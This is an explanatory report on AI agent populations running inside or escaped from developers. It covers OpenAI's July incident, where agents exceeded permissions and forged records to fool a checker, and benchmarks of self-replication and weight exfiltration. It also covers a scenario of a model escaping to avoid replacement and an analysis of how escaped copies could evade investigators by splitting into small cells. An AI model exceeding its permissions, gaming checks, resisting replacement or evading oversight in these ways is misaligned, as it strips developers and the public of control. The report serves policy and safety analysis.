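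CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, so the company doesn't attribute everything to a faulty test either. The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the questions that would most help decide between these readings, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

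## Unauthorised copies inside the company and escaped copies outside it

OpenAI's July agents stayed on the company's hardware, but nobody there had approved the group they formed. They fall between the two cases people usually discuss, which are sanctioned populations, such as Anthropic's research agents, and escaped ones. An unauthorised population inside the company can use the same chips as a sanctioned one but, like escaped copies, has to avoid notice.

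### What a model must do to survive outside

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a benchmark of the abilities that an escape would take. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an accident and works back through everything that has to happen first. They arrived at four things a model would have to do:

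- obtain resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
- get its weights out of the developer's systems
- install itself on new machines
- persist there, keeping its access and staying out of human control for long periods

The tasks fall into 20 families. In one, an agent has to sign up for a cloud computing account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to move a model's weights to a different server past security of varying strength. A third tests whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and whether that copy can then do the same. All the tasks ran in sandboxes with simulated payment firms and cloud providers.

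RepliBench tests the parts of an escape separately. A model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate on its own, so failing the benchmark is evidence of safety. Passing is weaker evidence of danger, because the model might still fail to combine the parts on real systems.

The best model in the 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 task families, and the hardest versions of nine. Passing required a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds one time in 14 would pass. How generous this standard is depends on the task. An agent that fails to open an account with one cloud company can try another, but an agent that fails to steal its own weights may set off an alarm on the first attempt.

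The models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well, and they talked some simulated people into giving them money. They failed completely at "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that financial firms use, which required a fake identity card and a matching selfie. They could get weights past simple security but not past more realistic defences, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The scores may understate what a willing model could have done, because the AI Security Institute saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had not started and others refuse after noticing that the setting was simulated.

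Models have improved a great deal since then. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes newer tests at Anthropic on networks of cheap devices. One open model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The researchers had deliberately left those simulated devices unprotected. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, far too many for such devices, so instead of copying itself, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each machine.

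Models with 30 billion weights or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to carry them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a program that can improvise its way into unfamiliar devices would be hard to contain.

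### What a sanctioned population gets for free

An authorised population gets all four of RepliBench's requirements from its developer. The company has bought the chips and pays for the electricity. The weights are already on its servers, its software loads them, and its staff keep the copies running because they are useful. Only persistence is conditional, since the company can retire a model whenever it has trained a better one.

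A model that scored zero on RepliBench could therefore still run in millions of copies on its developer's hardware. AISI's argument from inability is a good reason not to worry that a weak model will escape, but it doesn't apply to what the same model might do inside the company.

An unauthorised population inside the company has most of the same advantages. It can use weights that are already loaded, and it doesn't need money. But it has no right to the computing it uses, so it has to find chips whose use nobody will question, or work within sessions that staff started for another purpose, as the July agents did. It also has to keep running against the wishes of the machines' owners.

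### Numbers for escaped copies

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), an independent variation on AI 2027, gives figures for escaped copies. Its story diverges from the original in mid-2026, when someone publishes the weights of a model that can replicate. Some people run the model carelessly. Others send copies out on purpose, with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running, and by early 2027 there are about a million. In reply to a reader, Ånestrand doubted that there could be more than a few million escaped copies of Agent-2, the model most of them run by then, because it is so large.

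Most of these copies still work for somebody. About 70% concentrate on making money, and most of those pay the people or companies that launched them. Another 20% wage cyberwarfare with government resources. Somebody authorised these copies at the start, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can direct or stop them any longer.

The forecast for November 2026 is more than three times the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform that August. A company's advantage over escaped copies is how many agents it could run if it chose to. We can estimate the hardware behind the forecast from NVIDIA's benchmark figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. At 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, 100,000 agents need about 1,700 chips, and a million need about 17,000. At 1.4 agents per H200, the same numbers of agents need about 71,000 and 710,000 chips. Escaped copies would probably have to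 rent chips from providers that ask few questions, and many of those chips would be older. On H200s, the million copies of early 2027 would use computing power equal to roughly two thirds of everything OpenAI had in 2025.

Paying for the hardware might be easier than finding it. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H200, each agent would have to earn about $34 a day to cover its share. That is less than many professionals charge for an hour's work, so a capable agent could pay for its hardware if it found customers.

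Copies that couldn't rent chips might take over household devices, whose chips are far weaker. Zhou and Freeman's team split a Google model with 26 billion weights across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, because no single box had enough memory for it, and together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a copy would need three days to a month to write the 100,000 to one million tokens that GPT-5 typically needed for programming work that takes a human an hour, and a model this small would often fail at the work anyway.

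Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate for a whole network of such devices. A fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked machines, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but its combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s. If every copy ran at 0.39 tokens per second, the fleet would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips produces nearly eight times as many while running a model with a trillion weights.

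The table sets these cases beside OpenAI's inference hardware in 2025.

| | Company's own cluster | Escaped, on rented chips | Escaped, on household devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | about 10 million possible | 100,000 in Ånestrand's forecast | about 133,000 possible |
| Hardware | equal to about 480,000 H100s | between 1,700 GB300s and 71,000 H200s | equal to at most 40 H100s |
| Speed of each copy | 35 tokens per second | 30 tokens per second | 0.39 tokens per second |
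| Communication | shared files on the company's network | messages over the internet | the internet, perhaps even between parts of one copy |
| Research tools | training cluster, code, results of past experiments | further training of existing weights, better software around the model | little beyond notes from earlier copies |

Escaped copies are least disadvantaged in communication, because messages are short and any copy with an internet connection can send them. In Anthropic's tests, a model with nine billion weights set itself up on new hardware 45% of the time, and 61% to 84% of the time when each generation of copies left notes for the next. Escaped copies could build up experience this way without a data centre, though an investigator might find any message they send.

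The lack of research tools does more lasting damage. In Ånestrand's scenario, escaped copies don't have the computing power to train a better model from scratch, so they can only fine-tune their weights or improve the software around them, while the copies inside the company work on its next model. Escaped copies improve mostly by getting a developer's newer weights. This happens within a month of the American government deploying Agent-2 for cyberwarfare. Someone at a cloud provider copies the weights and sells them on the dark web, a few copies of Agent-2 are tricked into handing over their own, and most of the rogue population switches to the new model.

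Copies also multiply more slowly outside the company. A company can open a new session on a rack that has already loaded the weights. On the cheap devices, getting a smaller model running took 28 to 51 hours, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a population like this to double in a matter of days. At five days per doubling, one copy would become 100,000 in about 12 weeks if nobody interfered. That is slower than a computer worm spreads, but still fast compared with how quickly governments act.

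### How the forecast for 2026 has fared

Ånestrand expected the first model able to replicate on its own to appear in early 2026, and a wave of escaped copies about six months later. The first prediction has been fairly accurate. GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, can do a simplified version of the whole replication process, though the tests were run under easy conditions.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) divides such activity into four types. Sourbut, who helped write RepliBench, judged that AI had already broken into other people's systems and broken out of its own. On 9 October he still classed full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps close. No self-sustaining escaped population seems to have come to light since then. A small one could exist undetected, but 100,000 copies, most of them trying to make money and a fifth attacking computer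 systems, would be hard to overlook.

The nearest real case is a criminal AI agent described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the agent's instructions using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's makers meant it to run on other people's AI models without paying, take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The decoy never executed the agent's tools, so the capture is evidence of what the makers wanted but not of how well the agent works.

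This resembles the forecast in that people send an agent out to make money with computing power it doesn't own. But the agent has no weights of its own, and it would stop if the owners of the borrowed models closed off access. Criminals who can borrow a strong model from a careless owner have little use for one that can keep itself running, which may partly explain why the wave is late.

### METR's assessment of the middle position

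METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR asked whether agents used inside AI companies could have started one, and how well it could have withstood efforts to find or stop it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI.

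METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

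METR found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a group in hiding would need most. Agents facing hard tasks routinely cheated or exceeded their permissions, sometimes egregiously, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of no agent that had done so to gain lasting power. The most likely rogue deployment in early 2026 was therefore a group of agents trying too hard to finish a task.

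That is close to what happened at OpenAI four months later. The July group was much larger than "small" suggests, but it fits the limits METR described, because it went unrecognised while nobody was investigating it and lasted only hours once OpenAI set out to stop its runs. METR had also predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the months after its assessment.

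METR acknowledges the pilot's weaknesses. A company could withdraw silently any time before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and left. Companies could remove or anonymise details about themselves. METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These weaknesses give little reason to doubt the main conclusion, which METR wrote without needing the companies' approval. But the conclusion covers the four companies as a group, and one could have been considerably better or worse placed than the others.

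METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second assessment of all four companies seems to have appeared by mid-November, and METR's reviews that autumn covered only Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

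Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. For its November review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact. This access is deeper than the pilot's, but it covers only one of the four companies.

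### One switch or none

Escaped copies lack the abundant hardware of a population inside a company, but they also have no single owner who can turn them all off. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments can't eliminate the rogue copies without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they go after the most harmful ones and regulate the sale of computing power. Zhou and Freeman's hypothetical network of household devices also has no central point to shut off.

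Whether copies are more dangerous inside the company or outside it depends partly on what they want. An agent that wants to influence research has good reason to stay inside, where the research happens, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. But the owner can shut down copies inside the company, which gives them a reason to leave. In *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, a companion piece to the Rogue Replication scenario, Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 after it discovers that the company plans to replace it with a safer model. A model that expects to be removed gives up little by leaving, so the risk of escape is probably greatest just before the owner removes it.

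Escaped copies may also be short of computing power only temporarily. Anthropic suggests that a network of hijacked household devices could be used to find a way into data centres, according to Geo News, and Dario Amodei warned in September that AI could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet within a year or sooner. Going by the estimate of 40 H100s, the household network looks weak by itself. It would matter much more if the copies on it could break into better hardware, but models that fit on a TV box can't yet copy themselves reliably.

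People who doubt that escaped copies could become numerous often argue that a larger population would be easier to detect. Each copy needs a machine, a way to pay for it or steal it, and some contact with other copies, and each of these can attract attention. If every copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of making a mistake that exposed it, a group of 100 would go about ten days on average before its first mistake, while a population of 100,000 would make about a hundred mistakes a day.

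The reply is that a slip does the escaped population little harm unless it leads investigators to other copies. Escaped copies could split into separate cells that share no accounts, machines or messages, much as hacker networks and insurgent groups do, and such groups have been hard to stamp out even when governments spent heavily on it. If a slip exposes only one cell, the size of the cells matters, not the size of the whole population. Suppose each copy has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping each day, the copies double every five days when left alone, and investigators remove an entire cell after each slip. A cell of 100 then has about a 10% chance of removal each day, but the population would have to lose about 13% a day to stop growing, so it keeps growing. With cells of 1,000, investigators would remove about 63% of the population every day, and it would collapse. The population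 would stop growing once cells reached about 140 copies.

Dividing into cells of that size would help the escaped population survive, but the cells could not pool their work without creating links that would expose them. The 100,000 copies would become something like a thousand small teams that know nothing of one another. They would be hard to eradicate but poor at any project that needs thousands of workers. A company's population, by contrast, can cooperate at full size because it does not need to hide from its owner.

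The arithmetic also assumes that investigators learn nothing about the other cells when they capture one. Copies with the same weights tend to make the same choices, as the mailboxes at OpenAI suggest, so cells that never communicate may still choose similar hiding places and make similar mistakes. If investigators learned enough from the first few cells to double their chance of detecting each remaining copy, the largest cell that could keep growing would shrink from about 140 copies to about 70.

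## How laws and company policies treat AI that is used only inside its developer

Company safety policies, like RepliBench, first focused on the risk that a model might leave its developer's computers. Since 2024 the leading developers have shifted their main focus from whether a model can copy itself onto other machines to whether it can do AI research, which it could do without leaving. Laws are less consistent. California regulates risks from models used only inside their developer, while the European Union's main duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. None of these policies or laws limits how many copies of a model a developer may run, how fast they may run or how many chips they may use.

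### How research ability replaced replication

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Any model that reached the policy's threshold for "autonomous replication", roughly the abilities that RepliBench tests, would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which only prompts more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had adopted the threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and it now believed that replication at the levels it first had in mind "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard", its next tier of safeguards.

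The same update added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, because AI might then progress faster than the company could evaluate new risks. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research and one for a model that dramatically sped up progress. Two months later it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders who might steal model weights. It argued in part that the danger from a model able to do entry-level research usually lay in "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on theft.

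By February 2026 the entry-level threshold was becoming hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but found that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Later that month it rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has a single threshold for automated research, which a developer can meet in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
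- AI progress has doubled in pace, or the company expects it to, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, or 81 times over two years. To gain 81 times in one year while computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of software progress.

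In July Anthropic also specified that steady progress does not meet the acceleration test, even if AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. An AI workforce could therefore do most of a company's research without meeting that test, as long as a shortage of chips for experiments held overall progress to its old pace. It might still meet the replacement test.

OpenAI made a similar change. Its first framework, from 2023, had a category for model autonomy that covered both replication and research. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical abilities, cyberattack abilities and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication became a "research category". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI uses that label for emerging risks it does not yet understand well. A model is "High" in self-improvement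 if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in the same way. The May 2024 version had a capability level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that level and kept those for models that speed up or automate AI research.

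The companies' decision to demote replication makes sense for their own models, since a developer supplies everything that an escaped copy would have to find for itself. But replication still matters for open models. Anthropic researchers have since watched one spread across a test network of unprotected devices, and no company's threshold restricts the people who download it.

### What the companies must do about models they use themselves

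Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover publicly released models and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research go significantly beyond those of earlier models. This includes at least any model the company deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. The term "large-scale", which the policy does not define, is its closest reference to the number of copies running.

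Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff and models. It recommends much more for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that no insider could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and its controls should apply even to the chief executive. The developer should also consider whether its own AI has manipulated the safety evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

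Anthropic's original, stricter policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic says it dropped the promise because pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. It now commits to delaying a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, and its own are worse. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but neither commitment is likely to bind it because OpenAI is so close behind or ahead. Crossing the threshold does guarantee that an outside reviewer has access to a nearly unredacted risk report whenever the public version leaves out important information.

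OpenAI's framework also covers in-house use, but unevenly. If a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, the framework requires tighter security, which protects the weights from theft but does little to control how the model behaves when OpenAI uses it. If a model reaches the High level for cyberattack ability, the framework probably also requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, regardless of what OpenAI plans to do with the model.

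OpenAI and safety experts have disagreed about when its policy requires misalignment safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex's cyberattack capability High, and safety experts accused the company of skipping the safeguards. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which the model had not shown it could do. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*… (2026) points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly ran independently for days, which would seem to meet the condition even on OpenAI's reading.

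In August OpenAI began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No new version seems to have appeared by early December, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's current practices. A model must have a safety review before it is deployed internally and another before it is released to customers. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also uses teams of its strongest models to test the containment, including whether they can reach agents they should not be able to talk to. As the July agents showed, work inside the company is a deployment in its own right, and these rules treat it as one. Google DeepMind had already extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments in September 2025.

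### California's law on internal use

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

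The framework must cover use inside the company. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a developer must assess a frontier model's risks and its own safeguards before using the model "extensively" in-house, just as it must before public release. It must also address the chance that a model gets around the company's internal oversight. The law does not define "extensively", so running ten thousand agents might count as extensive use at one company but not at another.

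Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The summaries are not public. The bill prescribes no particular standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages the risk, but could in principle comply with a poor explanation.

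Separate rules cover "critical safety incidents". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out four kinds:

- Someone gains access to, alters or removes the weights without authorisation, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

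Only the last of these, the deception clause, can apply before anyone is hurt, and it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's duty to report its July incident would depend on this clause, because no weights are known to have left the company and nobody seems to have been injured. The agents forged records to fool a checker, but the test was meant to measure cyberattacks, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. Even so, it is debatable whether cheating on a test makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

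A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each report must disclose whether the incident involved internal use, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The state may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through records requests. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, little more than the price of the computing that two or three of OpenAI's heaviest users use in a month.

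### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer that uses its own model only for internal processes is also generally exempt from the rules for general-purpose models, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. An AI workforce that improves the company's next commercial model is harder to classify, because its work is internal but the product depends on it. Under a narrow reading, the internal-use exemption would not cover it.

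The EU AI Act treats a model differently once its developer means to sell it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk over the model's whole life. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, counts loss of control among these risks. It also suggests triggers for quick tests of a model, such as the computing power used to run it. That is closer to a measure of population size than anything in SB 53, but each company chooses its own triggers.

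So the Act can apply to in-house use of a model that the developer plans to release to customers. A company that kept its best model for its own research and sold only weaker models trained from it would have a strong argument that the best model was exempt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, covers models that fall under the Act. OpenAI handles risks beyond its legal duties in its Preparedness Framework, which it can change at will.

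New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it resembles SB 53 on most points, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows.

| Rules | What triggers them | Do they reach a model that is never sold? | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, or heavy reliance on AI in sensitive work | Yes | Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled |
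| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Levels of dangerous ability | Yes, most fully at the Critical level | Whether new generations arrive five times as fast |
| SB 53 (in force) | Training computation and the developer's revenue | Yes | Computation used in training |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Putting a model on the market | Only in some cases | Computation used in training |

The hardware threshold in the laws covers only training, so a developer can add chips for running its models without crossing any legal limit. The companies' thresholds are more relevant because they track the pace of AI progress, but this is mostly a lagging measure, which detects an AI workforce only after it has affected that pace.

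### The case for regulating internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, is the fullest early treatment of this problem. It argues that companies will use their most advanced systems in-house first, so many of the benefits and dangers will arise there before the public sees them. It focuses on the two dangers portrayed in AI 2027: a misaligned AI shaping its successors, and a few people gaining great power unnoticed. It found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law.

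Testing a product only before its release makes sense when the buyer bears the main risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. An AI company is more like a laboratory that grows dangerous viruses, which puts its neighbours at risk whether or not it sells anything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the July incident, acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as models become more capable.

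### Secrecy, cost and enforcement

Companies have real reasons to keep their internal use of AI secret. A list of what the agents are working on, with results, would help competitors. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, provided they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid much of this problem, but the regulator has to understand them. California's reports go to its emergency office, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes and may lack the expertise.

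Another way to oversee internal AI use is to have outside assessors work inside the company. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Zvi describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will send six people for four months to look at internal use as well as training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi thinks the arrangement is good but falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

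OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On fixed hardware, that would mean about a sixth less work. This is a large disadvantage for a company that does it alone and a much smaller one if its competitors do it too, which is an argument for a law. A U.S. law could put American developers on an equal footing, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

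Enforcement is the hardest objection to meet. Unlike a sale, a company's in-house use of a model is visible only to insiders, and the thresholds leave much to the company's judgement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for certifying its own results and notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card with no outside evaluators. OpenAI has also not defined a "generational" improvement. The speed-up must last several months before it crosses the threshold, and seven months at five times the normal pace would be nearly three years of progress. The article proposes instead to halt development once models can complete half of the tasks that take people two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be clearer, but building and timing two-month tasks would be slow.

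A cap or reporting duty based on hardware would be easier to check than any of these. Companies already collect the figures. Anthropic knows how many agents run on its main platform, and OpenAI tracks how much research computing its coding agents use. A count of agents alone would be a poor measure because it ignores their speed and ability. The share of a developer's accelerators that run AI for its own research would be harder to manipulate, but it would also be among the figures companies most want to keep secret.

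### Limits on speed

Some recent proposals directly target the pace of automated research, including *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. By August, the biggest question in the debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, according to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for American legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), they include risk assessments covering a company's internal training and use of models, with testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. Under the proposal, the government could block a company from training or running a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching progress on safety. Amodei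 also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones.

Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from dangerously capable AI, in which case six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

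If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research about 15% of the time. A 60-day wait would do so about two thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait would keep research permanently one model behind.

Even then, the workforce would not shrink, because all the agents could keep working with the previous model. The developer would lose only the new model's advantage over the previous one during the wait. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, increased computing on other models made up for most of the drop. The wait also applies only to research meant to improve capabilities. Much safety research, such as finding better ways to train a model on imperfect labels, could count as either safety or capabilities work.

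OpenAI answered within hours with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. It would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would let a developer pass one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. At the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model's perplexity is also the same whether a company runs ten copies or ten million. OpenAI did not settle how the limits would be enforced.

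Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*… (2026). According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. A bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has argued that strict rules would slow the United States and help China catch up.
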